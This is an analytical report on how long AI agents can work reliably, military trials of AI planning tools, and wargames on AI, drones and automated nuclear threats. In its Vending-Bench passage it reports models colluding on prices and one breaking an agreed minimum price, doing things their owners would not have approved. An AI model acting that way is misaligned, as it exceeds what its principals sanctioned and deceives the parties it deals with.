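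Time horizons have grown quickly. According to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

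The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR's 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest (METR, 2026).

Outside analysts have also checked the figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Growth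 from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rapid progress is well established, but the "16 hours" figure is too uncertain for a commander to treat as a specification.

### From half the time to most of the time

A military staff would seldom accept a tool that fails half the time. A simple model shows what a 16-hour horizon could mean at higher standards of reliability. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of task length, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/16.

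For an 80 percent chance of success, the task can be at most 5.2 hours long. The chance halves with every 16 hours of task length, so the chance of finishing a 72-hour task is 0.5 to the power 4.5, or about 4 percent. These lengths are hours of human work. An agent four times as fast as a person would spend 18 hours on the 72-hour task, so the 4 percent figure does not mean that the agent wears out on the third day.

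The model overestimates performance on the shorter tasks. The reported 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, well below 5.2 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours, which is also below 5.2 hours.

The estimated chance of finishing the 72-hour task depends heavily on how success rates are assumed to fall as tasks get longer. If the error rate that gives 80 percent success at 3 hours 6 minutes stayed constant, the chance would be 0.6 percent. A curve of the type METR fits, drawn through 80 percent at 3 hours 6 minutes and 50 percent at 16 hours, gives about 22 percent. METR's measurements can't show which estimate is closer, because 72 hours is far beyond the range in which they are reliable.

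The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended more on the task than on chance during the attempt.

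This limits how much an agent can gain by retrying all night. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5 percent of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50 percent chance on the mixed tasks, three attempts would solve only 62.5 percent of tasks, and no number of attempts could solve more than two-thirds. Someone would also have to identify the successful attempt.

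### Real work and judgement

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most concern software, machine learning or computer security. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole. Cyber operations resemble METR's tasks more than staff planning does, and agents have already done much of the work in one espionage campaign.

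Figures from companies' records of their own work are lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and tasks that nobody could have solved.

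Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as three hours might therefore take a company's own expert 20 minutes. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully, and he is probably right, although he compares estimates for different models.

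At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Monitoring is the closest of these jobs to a night watch, so this result supports the old argument for giving dull work to machines, although agents still failed at about one in five monitoring tasks.

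In METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities of AI systems as increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models designed tests for other AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

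Agents and tired people may therefore have similar strengths. Harrison and Horne found that people who have missed a night's sleep can still do logical work with clear rules, which is also the work agents do most reliably. Tired commanders most need help noticing that the plan no longer fits the situation, and the evidence for agents is weakest on this kind of judgement.

### A simulated year in business

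*Vending-Bench* (2025) directly tests whether an agent stays coherent over a long period by having it run a simulated vending machine. The agent orders goods, keeps track of stock and sets prices. None of these jobs is hard by itself, but performance often got worse as the simulation went on. Some runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, two of the best models at the time, beat the human baseline, but the models' results varied more than a person's would.

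This variation matters more to an army than the best score does. A supply officer who performs slightly worse than an agent on average but never forgets a convoy may be the safer choice.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent must now run its business for a full simulated year and deal with delays and suppliers who try to cheat it. Its score is the average of five runs. Newer models can manage the year. In a competitive version in August 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email each other, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models coordinated their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent can stay coherent for the whole simulation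 and still do things its owner would not have approved.

Agents do much worse in *MerchantBench*, a test in which they run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The shop draws on 98,843 real product records, and the agent has 26 software tools. Many results arrive late, so the agent has to follow each order and revisit earlier decisions. *MerchantBench* reports that across 48 runs with eight models, the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3 percent of human participants' average net assets.

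*MerchantBench*, where results come late, is the more relevant test for a headquarters, which may learn only a week later that an order for ammunition was wrong. But neither test involves an enemy who is trying to destroy the business, and a simulated year takes far less than a year to run. Both test coherence over thousands of steps and provide little evidence about keeping a system running through months of war. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes in the conference talk *Vending-Bench* how the company has moved on to real cafes, shops and radio stations, where clock time does matter.

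### What takes the place of tiredness

Agents do not get sleepy, but several other things interrupt or spoil their work.

An agent that wrongly records early in the night that a bridge is open may build every later plan on that error. The agents in the original *Vending-Bench* sometimes misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. Tired people make similar mistakes, but their colleagues can usually see that they are tired, whereas an agent's text may look as fluent at six in the morning as at midnight.

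*Lost context* is a related problem. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long job produces more text than fits, so the software around the model has to shorten or discard older material, and a detail that seemed unimportant on Monday may be missing on Thursday. An agent's work therefore still involves something like a handover between watches. However, the original *Vending-Bench* found no clear link between when the window filled up and when an agent failed, so larger windows alone may not prevent these failures.

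More running time also brings diminishing returns. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. People working on the same problem needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent improvement. The best two models gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and others made no real progress. METR has repeatedly seen agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people on large ones. If planning follows the same pattern, an agent's first hour of work on a plan will be worth much more than its eighth.

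*Outages* stop agents altogether. METR tests agents under good conditions, and its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but it often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. With the checks that follow, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A field headquarters would have fewer engineers to fix failures and an enemy trying to cause them.

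Finally, agents need *computing power and electricity*, which are scarce even for rich companies. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An army would have to either run the models on its own servers near the front, which need generators and fuel, or use a distant data centre, which needs a communications link that the enemy can jam or cut. If a generator or link fails, all the agents that depend on it stop at once, whereas officers in three watches sleep at different times, so somebody is always awake.

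## Trials of AI in military planning staffs

The published trials of AI in headquarters test speed but not endurance. In the head-to-head contests, people spent between a few minutes and about five hours on a task, so nobody had to go without sleep.

### Options in seconds

The US Air Force ran three such contests in 2025 under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and software from private companies both had to produce *courses of action* for the same simulated problems. These are the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. One plan might send a bomber in from the north with a tanker aircraft, and another from the sea with a jammer.

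After DASH-1, the officer then leading the programme said machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

In DASH-2, people and software matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that some of the software's options were not viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, which only someone who knew the sensor would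 notice.

The size of the gain depends on what one counts. The software delivered a set of options 120 times faster, in eight seconds rather than 16 minutes. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and calculated a 400-fold gain. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, put the gain at 16-fold.

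The 400-fold figure is the least useful to a commander, who can carry out only a few plans. According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools also ranked their solutions, so an officer could read the top few and skip the rest, but would then depend on the ranking. Ohlund values the surplus because it gives a commander alternatives when the situation changes.

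The department also described the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. This is compatible with Claude's complaint if people also made many mistakes, as they did in DASH-3. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools to this third experiment, which included American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems were harder and included protecting a disabled ship and moving aircraft from a damaged base. People took around 19 minutes, and the evaluators considered only 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software needed less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

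The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had also chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text for its software. Somebody would have to do that work in a war too, and the one-minute figure presumably excludes it.

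The result still deserves some weight, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and people forgot details that the best tools retained. But Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating that step would save less than 8 percent of the time.

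The Air Force organised these experiments and announced the results itself. It held a two-week follow-up experiment, MASH, in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as describing a "significant acceleration" in decisions, although the analysis was still under way.

### Mission analysis and the 36 percent claim

A trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a longer task. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared two teams on mission analysis, the second step of the Army's planning process. In this step, before anyone drafts a course of action, the staff works out what its orders require, what the enemy and the terrain look like, and which forces are available.

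Fourteen students did this by traditional methods in about five hours, although the stages that Weist and Kepley list add up to five and a half. Two students with AI agents finished in two hours, the first of which they spent setting up the agents. Elapsed time fell by 60 percent and labour by about 94 percent, from 70 working hours to 4, more because the team was smaller than because it worked faster.

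One agent read the orders and listed tasks, constraints and risks. Another studied the enemy and the terrain, a third merged the results, and a fourth turned them into a briefing. The fourth never saw the original documents, so it could not restore anything the others had left out. The briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame these omissions on gaps in the instructions.

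The agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students, but they could not draw maps. Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60 percent equivalent to the students', or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on graphics. Equivalence is a poor measure of quality, because a briefing that improved on the students' work would also differ from it. The figures come from a single contest, and Weist teaches at the college where Kepley was a student.

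Scale AI's planning system, Thunderforge, combines language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the arms company Anduril, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Its agents look for weaknesses in war plans that the planners missed. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reported that Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, a command official said Thunderforge would also assess courses of action in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Such an exercise can show whether officers find the system usable, but measuring any time saved would require a second staff doing the same work without it.

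Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) limits the claim to mission analysis. It reports that in tests by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed this step 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

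The study behind the figure does not seem to be public, so for now the figure is a company's claim about its own market. Neither page gives the organisation, the number of teams or the method of judging quality, and it is unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge. Scale AI also applies a result about one step, mission analysis, to planning as a whole. If that step took a third of the planning time and nothing else changed, planning would be only 12 percent faster.

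Some units report larger time savings on narrower jobs. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Hetrick was describing his own team's product, and his figures don't measure the quality of the work.

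### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim about smaller staffs comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition*, by Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System. Maven helps soldiers find targets in satellite images and other sensor data, then passes a proposed target to the people who must approve the strike, and on to the unit that will fire. The study reports that in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, about 20 staff using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American targeting cell during the 2003 Iraq war.

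This hundred-fold reduction is in people, not in time, and it comes from comparing an exercise with a war two decades earlier. Satellites, networks and weapons all changed in between, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. Probasco relied on interviews and a visit to one exercise because she wanted to explain how the corps built the system, not to measure it against a control group.

In these exercises, Maven was a decision-support system that depended on constant human attention. When the weather changed, one of its algorithms performed worse, and soldiers had to work with the developers to improve it. CSET has since recommended in *Beyond Targeting* that the Pentagon fund teams at the major commands to help with data and evaluation.

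Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. If 20 people split these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. This figure and the rest of the wartime record cannot by themselves show how good such decisions are.

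### Three designs for a staff with agents

Adding software to an existing staff may waste much of its speed, because each section still has to wait for the others. Modern staffs keep a division of labour that goes back to Napoleon's time, with separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and so on. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for CSIS, propose three replacements:

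- In the *networked* staff, each section shrinks to a few people with an agent of their own. The intelligence agent passes likely enemy moves straight to the artillery agent, and people check the results.
- In the *relational* staff, several teams of agents each write a complete plan. A person, probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses.
- In the *adaptive* staff, people work with a planning agent, while other agents test its plans against supplies, readiness and enemy movements. Their findings go back to the planning agent, and the plan is never final.

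If a commander wanted to hold a river line, the first design would therefore produce a plan assembled from the sections' work, the second would offer a choice between rival plans, and the third would produce a plan that changed as ammunition ran down.

To compare the designs, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini access to more than 200 texts on military doctrine, staff history and sociology. They asked each model how the three staffs would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing, and discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten officers each. The models rated the adaptive staff highest, with an average score of 4.39, followed by the relational staff at 3.90 and the networked staff at 3.59.

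Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario, but in their appendix the relational staff scored higher in the landing scenario, by 4.60 to 4.23. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) repeats that the adaptive staff beat the alternatives "in each case", which fits the three models' overall ratings but not their scores in each scenario. The adaptive staff's scenario scores also average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, though this is still the highest average of the three.

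The scores differ by more than chance would explain, but that shows only that the models consistently preferred one description to another. Nobody timed a staff at work, and the models did not score a traditional staff for comparison. The study therefore provides no evidence for its claim that small staffs with agents produced more viable options, faster, than traditional ones. Military Strategy Magazine points out that arguments for replacing the Napoleonic staff depend on the assumption that language models are suitable for military planning. The CSIS method could not test that assumption because it used language models as the judges.

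Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and recommend wargames between competing staff designs. In the study's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, they disclose that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work. They also used software from Scale AI, Strohmeyer's employer.

They think the relational staff, which depends most on human judgement, might be the safest at the start of a blockade, when a local incident could lead to a wider war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But they prefer the adaptive staff overall, partly for its speed.

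### Why faster planning may not speed up a campaign

Planning is only part of an operation. Suppose a force takes 20 hours to plan, 4 to get approval and 48 to move its units into place, for a cycle of 72 hours. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Change | Planning | Approval | Moving | Whole cycle | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 h | 4 h | 48 h | 72 h | – |
| Planning takes 1 hour | 1 h | 4 h | 48 h | 53 h | 26% |
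| The same, but approval takes twice as long | 1 h | 8 h | 48 h | 57 h | 21% |
| Planning is 36% faster | 12.8 h | 4 h | 48 h | 64.8 h | 10% |
| A better plan cuts 10 hours of movement | 20 h | 4 h | 38 h | 62 h | 14% |

Planning twenty times faster shortens the cycle by about a quarter. Even instant planning would shorten it by only 28 percent, because the other 52 hours would remain. Approval could well take longer, as in the third row, if the commander has more options to check. In DASH-2, an officer who spent two minutes on each of the software's ten options would have needed 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three of their own.

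If the staff plans its next operation while the current one is under way, the 24 hours of planning and approval fit inside the 48 hours of movement, so faster planning does not bring the next attack forward. It lets the staff start later and use more recent information. Planners could begin 5 hours before the units arrive, instead of 24, and still have approved orders ready.

If the staff works only 12 hours a day, 20 hours of planning take 32 hours to finish, because work stops for 12 hours overnight. Agents that plan at human speed could save those 12 hours, but so could a second shift of officers.

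Faster planning saves a larger share of the total time when forces hardly have to move. If jamming an enemy radar takes 19 minutes to plan, 2 to approve and almost no time to carry out, cutting the planning to 1 minute shortens the process from 21 minutes to 3, or by 86 percent. Software like the DASH tools could therefore matter a great deal in air defence, electronic warfare and missile strikes, and much less in a campaign that depends on ships and trucks.

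### Speed and Boyd's loop

Companies that sell faster planning often treat Boyd's OODA loop as a race. Critics of this reading stress the second step, *orient*, in which people work out what their observations mean. In the diagram Boyd drew in the 1990s, experience, culture and new information shape orientation, which affects what people notice and how they act. If a force misunderstands the battle, planning faster only means it makes mistakes sooner. For example, if planning software picks a camera that cannot see through the day's cloud, the drone will miss its target whether the plan took eight seconds or 16 minutes. Boyd was also interested in damaging the enemy's orientation, which a force can do with decoys and surprise without deciding any faster.

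Some advocates of speed accept part of this. Tadross and Jonker, for example, write that "speed is useless without trust".

Tempo relative to the enemy still matters, even though the critics are right about Boyd. A good plan to destroy a bridge is useless if it arrives after the enemy has crossed, when a rougher plan might have arrived in time. Even a modest time saving can change which side acts first. If the enemy in the invented example needs 60 hours for a cycle, cutting planning to one hour takes the force from 12 hours slower than the enemy to 7 hours faster.

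The lead lasts only until the enemy gets similar software. If the enemy also saves 19 hours, its cycle falls to 41 hours, while the first side's stays at 53. The enemy then completes about 29 percent more cycles than the first side, up from 20 percent before either side had the software.

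## Wargames and survey experiments with people

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. The organisers describe a situation, the players choose what to do, and either the organisers or an opposing team respond. If the game ends in a war that nobody wanted, the players' discussions show which decisions led to it and why each seemed reasonable at the time.

A wargame cannot show how probable such a war is. Lin-Greenberg (2022) cautions in *Wargame of Drones* that a game may show an action is plausible, but that a real crisis also depends on chance and the people involved. Organisers choose scenarios that force hard decisions, so three wars in ten games do not mean a 30 percent chance of war in a real crisis. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them take more risks. Games between language models are further limited because they produce data about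 the models, not people, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out.

Comparing several games is more informative than studying a single game. If researchers run the same scenario several times, assign the players at random and change only one detail, a difference in the results is evidence of that detail's effect. Survey experiments do the same with questionnaires. They can reach many more people, but each person answers alone, without the arguments and time pressure of a real staff.

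### Machine speed in a RAND game

The game that most directly supports the claim about speed comes from RAND. Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak, Robert Button and colleagues describe it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of crises and wars fought without nuclear weapons. To signal resolve, players gave their AI and autonomous systems more or less autonomy during the conflict. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

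The two findings could be connected, as a hypothetical case shows. A player sets a patrol ship to fire automatically, to show that his side will not back down. The opponent sends a drone towards the ship to test this, expecting a radio warning first, but the ship destroys the drone within seconds. The player chose the setting deliberately but did not expect the ship to open fire that day.

The ship's speed is only part of the cause in this example. A slower ship with the same orders would also have fired, though its captain might have had time to cancel them. RAND also blames factors other than speed: machines decide differently from people, many countries are willing to use them, and nobody has much experience with them. Measuring speed's contribution would take a second game with the same scenario and slower machines.

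The results also depend on how the organisers expect future machines to behave, because someone has to write the rules for any weapon that does not exist yet. In another RAND project, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include robotic vehicles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*). If the rules of a game let a machine fire before its owner can object, some of the escalation comes from the rules themselves.

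RAND's game is therefore good evidence that speed can lead to escalation, but it provides almost no evidence about how often that would happen. According to the study, machines are also likely to be worse than people at understanding the signals that calm a crisis. If an enemy ship turns away to reduce tension, software might mistake the turn for a move into position to attack.

### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

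CSIS ran a more controlled test for *Algorithmic Stability* in early 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power. Green State's ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both groups knew that Purple State used AI, but only one received an estimate of how extensively it did so, which put Purple State and Green State roughly level.

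The organisers had secretly scripted Purple State's moves so that it escalated in every round. After the opening crisis, it fired about 40 cruise missiles at bases in Orange State. Half got through, killing up to 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State military advisers. In the third round, Purple State attacked Green State itself, including its satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields.

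In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military and economic pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of responses they chose or in their overall severity. In the later rounds, the groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

The groups differed significantly only in their response to the widespread attacks of the third round. Players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple State a way out. Players who did not know chose stronger conventional attacks, hoping to shock Purple State into stopping. This fits a hint from the first round, when the uninformed players chose medium-strength responses 23 times, partly to find out what Purple State could do, and the informed players chose them 14 times.

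Uncertainty about an enemy's AI could plausibly lead people to attack harder, but this result is weak evidence that it does. CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.

The findings of no difference are also weak evidence, because the groups had only 14 or 15 players each and the game could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 20 percent of informed players would choose a military response, for example, the true figure for uninformed players would have to be about 70 percent for a standard test to detect the difference four times out of five.

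CSIS argues that its findings contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment could not compare a crisis with AI to one without it. One of the study's suggestions for future games is a rival without AI. The experiment also did not vary speed, since Purple State made the same moves in both groups.

The discussions are more revealing than the statistics. Informed players talked about disrupting the part of Purple State's network that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that if they cut Purple State's communications, its AI would give worse advice based on old information. Experienced officials evidently do not just accept the pace that machines set. But they proposed to gain time by attacking Purple State's command system, which could look like preparation for a first strike.

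Weaknesses in nuclear command systems can be dangerous whatever the speed of the crisis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some groups could carry out a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command network. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack.

### Restraint after losing a drone

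Lin-Greenberg expected machines to reduce the danger of escalation when an enemy destroys one instead of a crewed aircraft. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country in a dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

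All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunian targets, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Those who lost a crew spoke more angrily and insisted on recovering the bodies. Two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover them. But all the teams also weighed practical matters, such as how to prevent another attack without starting a war.

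The drone teams' proposed responses to the attack included a complaint at the United Nations, threats of sanctions and a show of force near the border. One team wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would have put pilots back within range of the missiles, and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

The deaths might explain the whole difference between the teams, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. He varied whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. The aircraft's price probably does not explain the difference between the teams either. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator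 about $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 discussed its crew and never its price.

Real governments have behaved in similar ways. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. These incidents differed in other ways too, but they make it less likely that the restraint was only a product of the games.

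The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* also emphasises casualties. It draws on interviews, an expert workshop in Washington and scenario exercises, and concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the deaths, not on whether a weapon uses AI. This is expert opinion, and the same experts think AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation.

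A calmer response to each incident does not necessarily mean fewer wars, because governments may take more risks with drones. In an earlier version of his paper, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argued that drones make the use of force more frequent while limiting escalation. Another of his games suggested that players are more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. Players in Tarraf and colleagues' board game often used robotic vehicles explicitly as bait, which few commanders would do with crewed ones.

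An invented example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose a country's crewed aircraft are attacked ten times a year and each attack has a 10 percent chance of leading to retaliatory strikes, which makes an average of one round of strikes a year. If using drones reduces that chance to 2 percent, 50 attacks a year would still lead to one round on average. In this example, drones reduce the number of retaliatory strikes only if attacks rise less than fivefold.

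MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later statement that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". These give governments more options for responding without going to war, but also for starting a confrontation.

All the players in these games had military experience, mostly in the American forces. Elected leaders might be more concerned than these players about looking weak to voters. Each team also faced a written scenario instead of a live opponent. The drone was an unarmed Predator, which people fly by remote control, so the games tested the effect of having no pilot on board and not the effect of machine decisions.

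### Threats that a computer would carry out

Handing a decision to a machine can also be a way to frighten an opponent. The argument comes from Schelling and uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A government could do something similar by letting a computer launch its nuclear weapons.

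The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still contact the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation makes a threat more effective. Participants in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the next version he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some participants read that Putin would decide himself whether to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

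The experiment had two rounds with members of the public and one with Members of Parliament. The table gives the effect of automation, compared with the same nuclear threat under human control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | up 12.3 points | higher | no significant change |
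| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no significant change | down about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | up more than 13 points | higher | no significant change |

The 2023 version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024 because a real system might allow someone to override it. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer significant. Automation may therefore be much less useful to a leader if opponents suspect he can still stop the machine.

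The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent with either kind of nuclear threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. They may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

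An explicit nuclear threat of either kind made more difference than automation did. In the 2023 study, 35 percent of the public thought a Russian nuclear strike likely if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending, so a leader who wins one dispute by making them may face a better-armed opponent in the next.

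Automating a nuclear threat can make the other side more likely to back down and still increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose NATO has a 50 percent chance of defying a threat that Putin controls, and he would launch 30 percent of the time if it did. The risk of a nuclear attack is then 15 percent. Automation might reduce the chance of defiance to 41 percent, so Russia would get its way more often. But if the machine launched 90 percent of the time when defied, the risk would more than double to about 37 percent. The nine-point drop in defiance comes from the MPs' responses, and the other probabilities are invented.

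The scenario also made the threat more believable by having British and American intelligence confirm that the system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove that such a system was on without revealing how it worked. The experiment varied who would make the decision, but both versions promised an immediate launch, so it is evidence about the loss of human control and not about speed.

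### Why the results disagree

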